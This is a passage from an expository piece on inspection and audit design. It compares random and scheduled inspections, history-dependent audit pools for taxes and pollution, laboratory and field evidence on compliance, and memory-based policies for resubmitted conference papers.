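A loss at time *t* counts for e^(−*ρt*) of its immediate value, where *ρ* measures impatience. This curve is convex (it falls steeply at first and then flattens), so randomizing inspection dates around a given average increases their expected weight, especially when *ρ* is large. This rate *ρ* is the discount rate plus the rate of breakdowns for a shirker, or plus the rate of breakthroughs for the inspector's costs. In the research example, *ρ* is 0.5 for the costs and 0.1 for the shirker, so randomizing adds more to the costs than to the threat. The reverse is true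 in the maintenance example. If work doesn't affect how long the project lasts, fixed and random dates are equally good.

These results assume that an inspection always detects past shirking. If shirking leaves evidence only gradually, a second inspection soon after the first reveals little new, so the inspector should space them out. Fixed dates are then best even for some maintenance work. When shirking greatly increases the risk of a breakdown, the best policy is to wait a while after each inspection and then hold the next one at a random time. If the evidence disappears soon after a shirker returns to work, a known date lets people shirk until just before the inspection, so the inspector should randomize.

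### Inspecting to learn as well as to deter

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator that relies on a firm's concern for its reputation instead of fines. The firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random times, and effort makes high quality more likely. Customers pay according to their belief about quality, and each inspection makes the true quality public.

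The firm makes its full effort only if the next inspection is always close enough. Let *T* be the time until that inspection, *r* the discount rate, *λ* the rate at which chance events reset quality, and *k* the cost of effort. At every moment, the average value of e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*) must be at least

*q* = *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*

Distant inspections motivate the firm less because it discounts the future and because today's quality may not last until then. With *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.45, *q* is 0.5. Fixed inspections must then come every 8.3 months, but random ones only once a year on average. With fixed dates, the incentive is just strong enough immediately after an inspection and stronger than necessary until the next one. Random inspections at a constant rate keep it just strong enough at all times.

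Random inspection dates beat fixed ones here even though effort doesn't affect how long the relationship lasts. An inspection reveals only current quality, and the effects of past shirking can disappear before the inspector arrives. This differs from the research example, where shirking left permanent evidence.

A regulator may also value the information itself. Parents can choose schools better, for example, if they know which ones are good. An inspection soon after the last one is then wasteful, because quality has probably not changed. Varas and colleagues find that the best policy can combine the two kinds of timing. Each firm gets an inspection-free period, at the end of which the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at a constant random rate. With the same numbers as before, several such policies would all keep firms working:

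| Inspection-free period | Share of firms the regulator inspects when it ends | Average inspections per firm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 months | 40% | 1.07 |
| 6 months | 65% | 1.18 |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 1.44 |

A regulator that cares only about effort should choose the first policy, which is purely random. The case for the last policy, which is purely periodic, grows stronger the more the regulator values information and the less incentive firms need to make an effort. Varas and colleagues see the same pattern in teaching, where professors often use surprise quizzes for material that students could cram without learning much, and scheduled exams for material that requires sustained study.

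### Inspectors who might stop inspecting

In all these examples, the submitter believes that the inspector will follow the announced policy. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) drops this assumption. In its model, a firm has to comply with a standard but sometimes fails even when it tries as hard as it can. Only the firm sees these failures as they happen. The inspector can ask for reports, impose fines and pay for inspections, but can't commit to a policy in advance.

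In the best equilibrium for the inspector, the firm makes its full effort and reports every failure:

1. While the firm reports that it is complying, it pays no fine and the inspector visits at fixed intervals.
2. When the firm reports a failure, the visits stop and it pays a steady fine until it complies again.
3. Early disclosure reduces the penalty, so the firm has no reason to hide a failure and hope to fix it before the next visit.

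Fixed dates give the inspector a reason to keep inspecting, because a firm that sees a missed date concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort. With random dates, the firm couldn't tell a skipped inspection from one that was never scheduled. Randomizing also has no advantage for an inspector who can't commit to a plan in advance. Such an inspector would randomize only if every possible date were equally good, and could then do just as well by always choosing the earliest.

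In the basic inspection game, an inspector who could not commit to a strategy in advance had to tolerate some violations. Full effort is possible here because the two sides interact repeatedly and failures tend to last long enough for the inspector to find them on a later visit.

Wagner and Knoepfle show that random inspections would be cheaper if the inspector could commit to them. They suggest having one institution plan the inspections and another carry them out, or inspecting a sample of firms and publishing publicly verifiable records so that anyone can count how many firms the inspector visited.

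The lack of commitment may help explain why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires aircraft inspections at fixed intervals. Varas and colleagues attribute this to the value of the information, and Wagner and Knoepfle add that a regulator may need to show that it is still vigilant. They also describe how the regulator came to rely on Boeing's own word, with the company certifying nearly all of its own work by 2018. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

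### Nursing homes between inspections

Many real inspections are unannounced but still fairly predictable. American nursing homes don't know the exact date of their next inspection, but the law requires one at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the last one. The results are public, and serious violations can lead to fines or the loss of government funding.

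Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied what nursing homes do between inspections. Researchers usually observe compliance only during inspections, but nursing homes must submit daily payroll records. Gandhi and colleagues combined these records for 2017 to 2019 with data on the use of antipsychotic drugs and physical restraints to make a weekly index of effort. They also used patient assessments and Medicare death records from 2013 to 2019.

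To isolate the effect of timing, they compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle, and adjusted for changes that affected all homes in the same calendar week. Effort jumped during the inspection, when homes brought in extra staff. It then declined for about 20 weeks, the period in which inspectors may return to check that a home has corrected its violations. Effort stayed low in the middle of the cycle, when the risk of an inspection was minimal, and rose again as the next one approached.

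Patient survival followed the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation went with 5.4% lower mortality, although effort typically varied by only a fraction of a standard deviation over the cycle. The effect came mainly from patients in their first 90 days at a home, many of whom were recovering from a hospital stay.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether homes might have produced this pattern by admitting healthier patients when they expected an inspection. They predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission, and the predictions barely changed over the cycle. Survival over periods of up to a year showed a similar pattern to survival over four weeks, so the extra effort did more than delay deaths by a few days. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles also increased their effort sooner, as expected if they were responding to the risk of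 inspection.

The researchers then built a model in which homes weigh the cost of effort against the violations an inspector might find. Recent effort affects the inspection result much more than earlier effort, so homes gain most by working hard just before a visit. The table shows the model's estimates for different inspection policies, compared with no inspections. In the table, "information" means the share of the regulator's uncertainty about quality that the inspections remove.

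| Policy | Lives saved per year | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Current number of inspections, on known dates | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current number, current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Current number, fully unpredictable | 978 | 54.8% |
| 25% more inspections, current timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more inspections, fully unpredictable | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Making the current nursing home inspections unpredictable would save about 92 more lives a year, roughly the same as carrying out 10% more inspections with the current timing. In the first version of the study, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) estimated the equivalent increase at 12%. The regulator would lose a little information because some homes would go much longer between visits. It would prefer the current timing only if it valued each percentage point of information at more than about 62 lives a year.

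Spreading the risk helps because effort rises quickly as the risk of inspection first increases, then more slowly. A steady, modest risk therefore produces more effort on average than a high risk concentrated in a few weeks. Lazear's struggling student did the opposite and ignored small risks completely. An inspector choosing between concentrated and spread-out checks needs to know which response to expect.

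The evidence that homes slacken between inspections is strong, but the estimate of 92 lives is less certain because it comes from a simulation, and no regulator has yet tested fully unpredictable timing on these homes. The simulation also assumes that behaviour during the 20 weeks after an inspection would stay the same.

Nursing homes already receive unannounced visits, so changing the schedule should be easy, but surprise inspections can be harder to arrange elsewhere. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider unannounced spot checks of AI developers but prefer continuous assessment, noting that companies may need time to arrange security and access for a surprise visit.

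Predictable timing also affects what an inspection measures. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) finds that nursing homes' strategic responses make inspection ratings a poor guide to their absolute quality. The ratings still predict which homes are better than others, so a family choosing between two homes can still use them, even if both provide worse care in an ordinary week than the inspectors saw.

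## Remembering the submitter: audits that depend on past results

Inspection ratings that show which nursing homes are better could also help a regulator decide which ones to visit more often. An evaluator that remembers past results can audit violators more closely and leave the rest alone. This adds to the penalty for a violation beyond the fine and rewards a clean record.

Economists first studied this idea in connection with income tax. *Incentive generating state dependent penalty system* (Landsberger and Meilijson, 1982) puts taxpayers whose last audit found full compliance in a pool with a low audit rate, and all others in a pool with a higher rate. When audits are very rare, this rule brings in at least twice as much revenue, before audit costs, as auditing everyone at the rule's average rate.

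*Dynamic history-dependent tax and environmental compliance monitoring of risk-averse firms* (Goldberg, Meilijson and Perlman, 2022) extended the analysis to higher audit rates and applied it to American tax data from 2010. In one example, a tax office that audits 5% of all firms could improve compliance and collect more revenue by cutting the rate to 2.5% for firms whose last audit was clean and keeping it at 5% for the rest. The office would also do fewer audits, because the reward for honesty is a lower audit rate. The result comes from a model in which every firm works out its best response, so real firms might react less.

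### Greenberg's three pools

Two years after Landsberger and Meilijson, Greenberg added a third pool. His scheme, in *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984), can reduce cheating to an arbitrarily low level on a fixed audit budget. It moves taxpayers between pools only after an audit:

| Pool | Size | Chance of an audit | After an honest return | After a false return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Moderate | Stay in pool 1 | Move to pool 2 |
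| 2 | Large | Low | Move to pool 1 | Move to pool 3 |
| 3 | Empty in theory | Certain | Stay in pool 3 | Stay in pool 3 |

In equilibrium, people cheat in pool 1 and report honestly in pool 2. Pool 3 serves as a threat, and nobody ends up in it. The tax office soon catches people in pool 1, so they leave it quickly. It rarely audits people in pool 2, so they leave that pool slowly. Most taxpayers are therefore in pool 2 at any time.

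Suppose an honest return costs a taxpayer 0.5 a year, and the fine for a false one is 1. The tax office audits 20% of pool 1 and 1% of pool 2 each year. Taxpayers then spend 0.01/(0.2 + 0.01), or 4.8%, of their time in pool 1, so over 95% of returns are honest. The office audits only 1.9% of taxpayers a year. If it ignored past results, it would have to audit half of them to make honesty worthwhile.

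However, the scheme works only if taxpayers are extraordinarily patient:

1. Cheating in pool 2 saves 0.5 and brings a 1% chance of a fine of 1, for an average gain of 0.49.
2. The threat of pool 3 has to outweigh this gain. Since the chance of an audit is only 1%, landing in pool 3 instead of pool 1 must cost the taxpayer at least 49.
3. In pool 3 the taxpayer pays 0.5 every year. Staying out of it saves an average of 0.3 a year, but only during the 4.8% of years spent in pool 1, so the long-run saving is about 0.014 a year.

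At that rate, a loss of 49 takes more than 3,400 years to build up, so the threat works only on someone with a discount factor of at least about 0.9997 per year. If the discount factor is 0.95, the tax office has to audit about 13% of pool 2 to keep people honest there. Taxpayers then return to pool 1 much sooner and cheat about 40% of the time. Greenberg's result therefore requires a small enough discount rate, and Goldberg and colleagues describe the scheme as optimal for infinitely patient players.

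Graetz and colleagues objected instead that Landsberger and Meilijson's rule and Greenberg's both choose whom to audit from past catches alone, ignoring the income a taxpayer reports this year. Real tax offices pay close attention to the current return.

### Harrington's two pools

In 1988 Winston Harrington used audit pools to explain why firms often complied with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were low. Regulators can't always raise the fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* that many American states cap them, for example at $5,000 a day.

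Harrington's scheme has a lenient pool, with rare audits and low fines, and a strict pool, with frequent audits and high fines. A firm moves to the strict pool when an audit in the lenient pool finds a violation. When an audit in the strict pool finds that the firm is complying, it returns to the lenient pool with a set probability. Otherwise, firms stay where they are.

To see how much a firm will pay to leave the strict pool, let *c* be its cost of complying per period and *β* its discount factor. The regulator audits with probability *p*₁ in the lenient pool and *p*₂ in the strict one. The fine is *F* in the strict pool and zero in the lenient one, and *u* is the chance of release after a clean audit. Let *L* and *S* be the firm's total expected cost, discounted to today, when it starts in the lenient or the strict pool.

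1. Complying in the strict pool costs *c* now and gives the firm a chance *p*₂*u* of release, which saves it *S* − *L* from the next period on.
2. Violating costs *p*₂*F* on average and gives no chance of release.
3. The firm therefore complies if *c* ≤ *p*₂*F* + *βp*₂*u*(*S* − *L*).
4. At the highest cost the firm will bear, it is indifferent between the two. *S* then equals the cost of violating in the strict pool forever, so *S* = *p*₂*F* + *βS*.
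5. In the lenient pool, the firm violates for free until an audit catches it, so *L* = *β*[(1 − *p*₁)*L* + *p*₁*S*].
6. Subtracting gives *S* − *L* = *p*₂*F*/(1 − *β* + *βp*₁).

The highest cost at which the firm complies in the strict pool is therefore

*p*₂*F* + *βp*₂*u* × *p*₂*F*/(1 − *β* + *βp*₁)

The first term is the expected fine, and the second is the value of the chance to escape. In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) derives a more general formula that allows for fines in the lenient pool and other rules for moving firms.

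Suppose the highest fine the law allows is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the audit rate is 0.5 in the strict pool and 0.1 outside it. A firm in the strict pool is always released after a clean audit. The expected fine there is 0.5 and the chance of release is worth 0.45 × 0.5/0.19 = 1.18, so a firm in the strict pool will comply if compliance costs less than about 1.68. A firm with a compliance cost of 1.5 will therefore comply. No memoryless audit could make it comply, because paying the fine of 1 would be cheaper even if the regulator checked it in every period.

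The firm's choice is easier to understand without discounting. It complies for two periods on average, at a total cost of 3, before a clean audit releases it. It then violates for ten periods on average before its next audit in the lenient pool. If it never complied, it would pay an average of 0.5 per period, or 6 over the same twelve periods.

The regulator gets little compliance, because the firm complies only while it is in the strict pool, where it spends 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or a sixth, of its time.

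Changing one number at a time shows what the incentive depends on:

| Change to the example | Highest cost a firm will bear | Share of time a firm with a cost of 1 complies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 17% |
| Release after half of clean audits | 1.09 | 29% |
| No release | 0.50 | 0 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Audit rate of 0.3 in the lenient pool | 1.11 | 38% |

More audits in the lenient pool make firms less willing to comply in the strict one, because release to the lenient pool then spares them fewer audits. With an audit rate of 0.3 in the lenient pool, the firm with a cost of 1.5 would stop complying altogether. Strengthening the incentive for expensive compliance tends to reduce the share of time firms spend in compliance, and vice versa.

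Some field evidence supports rules like Harrington's. Helland, cited by Cason and Gangadharan, found that regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for three to six months after catching them in a violation. Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly. These findings don't prove that audit pools explain the high compliance that puzzled Harrington. *Regulatory dealing* suggests instead that a regulator overlooks violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others.

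### When audit pools don't help

Suppose the regulator wants a firm with a cost of 0.5 to comply all the time. A firm that always complies pays 0.5 per period in either pool, so moving it between pools neither punishes nor rewards it. Only the immediate fine can deter a violation in the lenient pool. With a maximum fine of 1, the regulator has to audit that pool half the time, as it would without pools. Friesen concludes that targeting has no advantage when the goal is full compliance. In both Greenberg's scheme and Harrington's, the reward for honesty is a period when violations carry a low expected penalty, so neither scheme can eliminate violations.

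Pools can even increase violations when compliance is cheap. In the worked case, the regulator audits a sixth of firms per period on average. If it audited every firm with that probability and set a fine of 1, any firm with a compliance cost below 0.17 would always comply. With the two pools, the same firm violates five sixths of the time, because the lenient pool has no fine. Identical firms also spend different amounts on pollution control, depending on which pool they are in. The same total reduction in pollution could therefore cost less if they shared it evenly.

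Friesen's own scheme requires fewer audits. A firm's incentive to comply in the strict pool depends on how long it expects to stay in the lenient pool afterwards, not on why it is sent back. The regulator can therefore stop auditing the lenient pool and instead move firms from it to the strict pool at random. If a tenth of them move each period, the highest bearable cost is still 1.68 and firms still comply a sixth of the time, but the average audit rate halves from 16.7% to 8.3%.

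Random transfers can't get firms with high costs to comply at a high rate. To make firms comply 80% of the time, the regulator has to keep them in the strict pool four times as long as in the lenient one. It can audit at most a quarter of the strict pool per period, since otherwise clean audits would release firms faster than transfers could replace them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest cost a firm will bear is then only about 0.31. Harrington's rules can still work for some firms with higher costs, though they require more audits.

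### Unknown costs and mistaken audits

Harrington assumed that firms were identical and that the regulator knew their compliance costs. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's results don't necessarily hold when firms have private information about their costs. In the worked case, for example, audit rates that suit a firm with a cost of 1.5 let a firm with a cost of 0.1 violate most of the time and have no effect on one with a cost of 2.

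Audits can also wrongly find violations. Harford (1991), in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, studied two pools in which such errors affect both the fines and the movement of firms between them. In Harrington's scheme, a false alarm lengthens a firm's stay in the strict pool. If 10% of audits of compliant firms raise a false alarm, the highest compliance cost a firm will bear in the worked case falls from 1.68 to about 1.52, so the firm with a cost of 1.5 still complies.

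False alarms are much more harmful in Greenberg's scheme because nobody can leave pool 3. Cason and Gangadharan point out that every firm eventually ends up there, and the regulator must then inspect all of them every period. In the tax example, a false alarm rate of 10% would send about 1% of taxpayers to pool 3 each decade. After two decades, auditing that pool would take as much work as the whole scheme did at the start. A record that never expires therefore requires either nearly perfect audits or a way to appeal.

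### Experiments with audit pools

Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) compared three audit rules in the laboratory: Harrington's pools, Friesen's random transfers and memoryless random auditing. Participants repeatedly chose between "Option A" and "Option B", neutral labels for complying and violating, with a single compliance cost throughout. Random auditing produced the highest compliance, Friesen's rule needed the fewest inspections, and Harrington's rule did well on compliance per inspection. In Harrington's pools, participants complied 12% of the time in the lenient pool, where theory predicted they would violate, and 75% of the time in the strict pool, where it predicted they would comply.

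Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's rules over a wider range of costs. Their 114 participants, all Purdue University students, each made 61 choices. The lenient pool had a 20% inspection rate and a fine of 50, while the strict pool had a 50% inspection rate and a fine of 300. After each period, the game had a 90% chance of continuing, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. The researchers varied the cost of complying and the chance of release after a clean inspection.

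By Friesen's formula, the highest cost worth bearing in the strict pool was about 350 when the chance of release was 90%, and about 170 when it was 10%. The table shows what participants in the strict pool did:

| Compliance cost | Chance of release | Prediction | Actual violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | Comply | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | Comply | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | Comply | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | Violate | 49% |
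| 375 | 90% | Violate | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | Violate | 81% |

The cost of 200 is the most informative case because it was higher than the average fine of 150 for violating. With a 90% chance of release, participants still complied 63% of the time. With a 10% chance, they complied less often, as the theory predicted, but the drop was much smaller than the predicted one from full compliance to none.

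Participants did respond to the incentives, but gradually. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer when mistakes are expensive. Risk aversion didn't help explain the results. Every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time, so the averages weren't due to a few people who always complied and a few who habitually cheated.

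A regulator should therefore not set its audit rates so that a firm only just prefers to comply. Friesen's cheapest scheme sets them this way, which may be one reason it produced less compliance in the laboratory than random auditing did.

Telling submitters how likely an audit is can also backfire. Alm's *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance* reports an experiment in which some participants were told they would certainly be audited and others that they would not. Compliance rose in the first group and fell in the second, and overall it fell. Being in the lenient pool similarly reassures submitters, though less strongly, so the pool is worthwhile only if the prospect of returning to it improves behaviour in the strict pool enough to outweigh the compliance lost in the lenient one.

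### Auditing earlier years

A pool changes how often the evaluator will check a submitter in the future. When old records still exist, the evaluator can instead audit earlier years after it finds a violation.

Suppose evading tax saves 1 a year, and anyone the tax office catches must pay 3 for each evaded year it finds. The office audits 20% of returns. If it checks only the current year, the expected penalty is 0.6, which is less than evasion saves. If it also checks the previous two years whenever it finds evasion, someone who evades every year has three chances of being caught for each evaded year, a total risk of 49%. The expected penalty per evaded year rises to 1.46, which is more than evasion saves.

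But a clean audit doesn't trigger a search of earlier years, so a taxpayer can hide past evasion by reporting honestly. The taxpayer's best plan in this example is to evade once and then report honestly until that year is too old to check. If an audit uncovers the evasion sooner, the taxpayer has nothing left to hide and can evade again the next year. Under this plan, the taxpayer evades in about 38% of years instead of all of them. The tax office does extra audits only of people it has already caught.

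In a 1993 experiment, Alm, Cronshaw and McKee compared random audits of 5% of returns with rules that added guaranteed audits of either past or future periods after a violation. As Cason and Gangadharan explain, auditing future periods worked less well than auditing past ones. Participants who faced future audits could cheat until they were caught and then avoid further penalties by being honest for the next two periods, while those who faced audits of past periods couldn't undo what they had already done.

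Compliance in the 1993 experiment was highest under a cut-off rule, which selects returns for audit because they report too little. This supports Graetz and colleagues' objection that an auditor shouldn't neglect the current return in favour of the taxpayer's past record.

Back-audits also need evidence that lasts. A tax office can ask for old receipts, but an environmental regulator usually can't measure what came out of a chimney last year. Cason and Gangadharan argue that forward-looking rules such as Harrington's are therefore practical in more areas.

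### What people do after an audit

These models assume that people understand how an audit affects their risk of being audited again. In laboratory experiments, however, compliance often drops right after an audit, even when that risk hasn't changed. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who are said to have sheltered in craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to hit the same spot.

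*Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 120 business students in Trento filed tax returns for 60 rounds. A student who reported honestly paid 200 in tax each round. The researchers told the students the chance of an audit was 15%, and carried out nine audits on a schedule that varied between groups. A student caught evading owed the unpaid tax plus a fine of three times that amount.

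When the audits came at random times, students were less likely to report honestly in the round after an audit. They may have thought another audit was unlikely, or they may have wanted to win back the fines they had paid. To separate these explanations, Kastlunger and colleagues looked at students who were fully honest when audited and so had no fine to recover. In 53% of these cases, the student paid less tax in the next round, and in 31% the student paid none. The researchers conclude that the main cause was a mistaken belief about the chance of another audit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because students who were already fully honest could not become more honest. Among some of the students who had paid fines, larger fines went with lower tax payments in the next round, so a wish to recover losses probably played a part too.

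The effect disappeared when the schedule began with three audits in a row and later included another consecutive pair. Students then became more honest after an audit, because they had learned that one audit didn't make the next less likely. Students audited every second round up to round 18 worked out the pattern and paid 17% less in taxes and fines than the other groups.

Early audits had a lasting but limited influence. In the group with all nine audits in the first 20 rounds, average payments reached 144 in rounds 11 to 20, then fell to 71 in the last ten rounds. In a follow-up experiment, moving one audit to round 31 kept payments stable until round 50. An evaluator can use its record of past audits to schedule such occasional reminders.

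Real audits usually have the opposite effect to the bomb crater. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans. They compared people whose 2014 returns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited with similar people it had not, using over 200 variables that included the risk scores the agency used to select returns. The effect depended on the kind of audit and on whether it began before the taxpayer had filed the next year's return:

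| Audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Reported tax rose 42% over two years | Rose 21% |
| By mail | Fell 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Rose 26% in the first year after the audit |

The decline after early mail audits was small: $71 in the first year and $127 in the second. But mail audits made up about 85% of all audits by 2023, and around half of them start early. The IRS relies on them because they cost an average of $564 each, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face audit. Audits of returns from 2010 to 2013 had similar effects.

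Beer and colleagues don't know why early mail audits have this effect. The impersonal format can't be the whole explanation, because later mail audits increased reported tax. Differences in the issues the audits covered didn't explain it either. In an earlier survey, most people the IRS had audited by mail said they had never been audited. Taxpayers who don't notice an audit can't take it as a warning, even if the agency keeps a careful record of it.

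Complying less after an audit can make sense. In Harrington's scheme, a firm that passes an audit in the strict pool moves to the lenient one, where it has good reason to start violating. The evader in the back-audit example also has good reason to cheat again once the tax office has dealt with the old evasion. In the Trento experiment, by contrast, the chance of an audit was supposed to be the same in every round, so the students gained nothing by complying less after an audit.

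### Escaping a bad record

A record of past conduct deters a submitter only if it is hard to leave behind. A company may be able to close and reopen under another name, and a website user can often open a new account in minutes. In the worked case, a new identity that starts in the lenient pool is worth about 2.3 to the firm whose compliance cost is 1.5. If a new identity costs less than it is worth, the firm will take one whenever it enters the strict pool and will never comply. In Greenberg's scheme, a new identity would be the only way out of the third pool.

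The regulator can respond by putting every newcomer in the strict pool. Changing names then achieves nothing, because the new name also starts in the strict pool. But honest newcomers also face strict audits until their first clean one, which takes two periods on average.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study the same problem on the internet, where people can misbehave under one name and return under another. They show that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. They also prove that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation in a large population of players who meet at random, have limited lifetimes, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. As long as new names are easy to get, distrust of newcomers is therefore a loss that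 the community can't avoid.

Making names harder to replace would reduce this problem. Friedman and Resnick describe a system, based on standard encryption, that gives each person one free pseudonym that cannot be replaced. Others could then hold people accountable for their past conduct without learning their identities.

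## Remembering the submission: caps, attached reviews and their side effects

If an evaluator keeps records by person, a submitter can escape a bad record by using a new name. The evaluator can prevent this by recording each item and the scores it has received, so that the record stays with the item whoever submits it.

Such a record can do much of the work of a consistent evaluator. Suppose the evaluator in the running example is as noisy as before but accepts an item only when the average of all its scores so far reaches 70. Because averaging reduces the noise, a lucky average becomes less likely with every attempt:

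| Attempt | Chance that the weak item's average is at least 70 | Chance that the weak item has passed by then | The same without memory | Chance that an item of quality 76 has passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 13.5% | 30.7% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 13.6% | 38.7% | 99.7% |

The four chances in the second column add up to less than 19%. The true total is lower, about 14%, because the attempts share scores and a lucky first score would already have ended the process. Allowing unlimited attempts would still leave it at about 14%.

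Pooling scores also rejects fewer good items than storing the first verdict, which would permanently reject 11.5% of items of quality 76. It requires less work than evaluating every item several times, because only resubmitted items need extra evaluations.

The de facto threshold doesn't move, however, because an item of quality 62.6 still has a 7% chance of passing on its first attempt, which makes one attempt worthwhile. The decision whether to resubmit does change. A weak item that has failed once has only a 1.8% chance of passing on the second attempt, so a submitter who knows only that it failed should stop. A submitter who also learns the score may try again, since an item that scored 69 needs a 71 next time, which happens 8% of the time.

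Averaging doesn't remove bias. With the 8-point surface feature, the weak item's average settles at 72, and the item has a 90% chance of passing within four attempts.

### Capping the number of attempts

A simpler record contains only the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues prove that capping this number doesn't change which papers well-informed authors submit. Suppose an author may submit a paper up to *k* times, has a chance *p* of acceptance each time, and takes the sure alternative after the last rejection.

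1. Each round fails with probability 1 − *p* and delays everything after it by one round, so it multiplies the value of what follows by *x* = *η*(1 − *p*).
2. The *k* attempts and the alternative are together worth *pV*(1 + *x* + … + *x*ᵏ⁻¹) + *x*ᵏ.
3. Unlimited attempts are worth *U* = *pV*/(1 − *x*), as before, so the total equals 1 + (*U* − 1)(1 − *x*ᵏ).
4. Since 1 − *x*ᵏ is always positive, the total is greater than 1 exactly when *U* is.

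A cap therefore reduces the gain from submitting but never turns it into a loss. Submitting the weak item is worth 1.51 with unlimited attempts, 1.39 with three and 1.19 with one, compared with 1 for the alternative.

The cap does change what happens to submitted papers. With three attempts, the weak item gets in 31% of the time instead of always, and it uses 2.7 evaluations on average instead of 8.7. But a cap works badly with the high pass mark that a memoryless evaluator needs to correct for the resubmission gap. At a pass mark of 77.4, an item of quality 76 has a 39% chance of passing per attempt, so a cap of three would permanently shut out 23% of such items.

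In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a lower cap likewise saves reviews but reduces the best quality the conference can achieve. When the cap is tight, extra reviews per round improve quality more, because good papers have fewer chances to recover from an unlucky round.

### Attaching old reviews

A conference can also attach a paper's earlier reviews to its resubmission and count them along with the new ones. Suppose half of all papers are good and each reviewer is right 75% of the time. A paper gets one favourable review and two unfavourable ones, so the chance that it is good is 25%. The author resubmits it unchanged and gets two favourable reviews and one unfavourable. A memoryless conference would now put the chance at 75%. With the old reviews attached, the paper has three favourable and three unfavourable reviews, and the chance is 50%.

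Zhang and colleagues simulated this policy with authors who were right about their papers only 75% of the time. They allowed up to five rounds and searched for the best acceptance thresholds in the first three. They also tested a policy that ignored the old reviews but could set a different threshold in each round. Both policies did better than a cap with a fixed threshold, mainly by requiring fewer reviews. The quality of the accepted papers rose only slightly.

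The best thresholds under both policies were usually strict in the first two rounds and more lenient afterwards, even though this favours papers that the conference has already rejected. Each rejection makes the author wait another round, which in these simulations halves the value of acceptance, so a strict start leads authors who doubt their papers to give up or never submit. Those who persist mostly have good reason to believe in their papers, so the conference needs less evidence from reviewers to accept them, and accepting them sooner saves reviews.

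If authors knew exactly how good their papers were, this kind of screening could in theory replace nearly all reviewing. The conference would reject every paper unread for several rounds, ask for one review in the next round, and accept any paper resubmitted after that. With the right number of rounds, only authors with good papers would find it worth waiting. Zhang and colleagues exclude such policies from their search as highly unrealistic.

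They call the gains from realistic policies modest and think that attached reviews are "unlikely to be a game changer". A memoryless conference with a well-chosen threshold already gets most of the benefit, because it deters authors from submitting weak papers. The simulations covered only the simplest version of the model, in which papers are either good or bad. There also seems to be general resistance to the idea, perhaps because authors fear that one mistaken review could stay attached to a paper for years.

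### What news of a rejection does to reviewers

Those fears have some basis. In Zhang and colleagues' model, reviewers judge a resubmitted paper just as they would a new one, and the conference combines the reviews afterwards. But real reviewers may judge a paper differently once they know another conference has rejected it.

Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested this in a randomized trial with 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's and junior PhD students at leading American universities. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers in the hope of joining the reviewer pool of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The first page of every paper carried a short author checklist. For about half the reviewers, chosen at random, the checklist included a line saying that NeurIPS had rejected the paper in 2019. The reviewers didn't know the researchers were studying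 the effect of this line.

Reviewers who saw it gave the papers an overall score 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Both groups reviewed the same papers, so differences in the papers can't explain the gap. Among the individual criteria, quality scores fell most, by 0.46 points on a 5-point scale. Both groups were equally confident in their judgments.

Lowering a score in response to a rejection can be rational, because a real rejection is some evidence against a paper. But an evaluator that pools old and new scores would count the first rejection twice, once in the record and again in the new reviewer's score. The errors in the two scores would no longer be independent, so averaging the scores would remove less noise than calculated above.

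When one reviewer who knew of the rejection and one who didn't scored the same paper, the reviewer who knew gave the higher score about 42% of the time, counting ties as half. If the noise is normally distributed, this corresponds roughly to a downward shift of 0.29 standard deviations, or 1.4 points in the running example. A borderline item of quality 71 would then have a 47% chance of passing on its second attempt instead of 58%, even without pooling.

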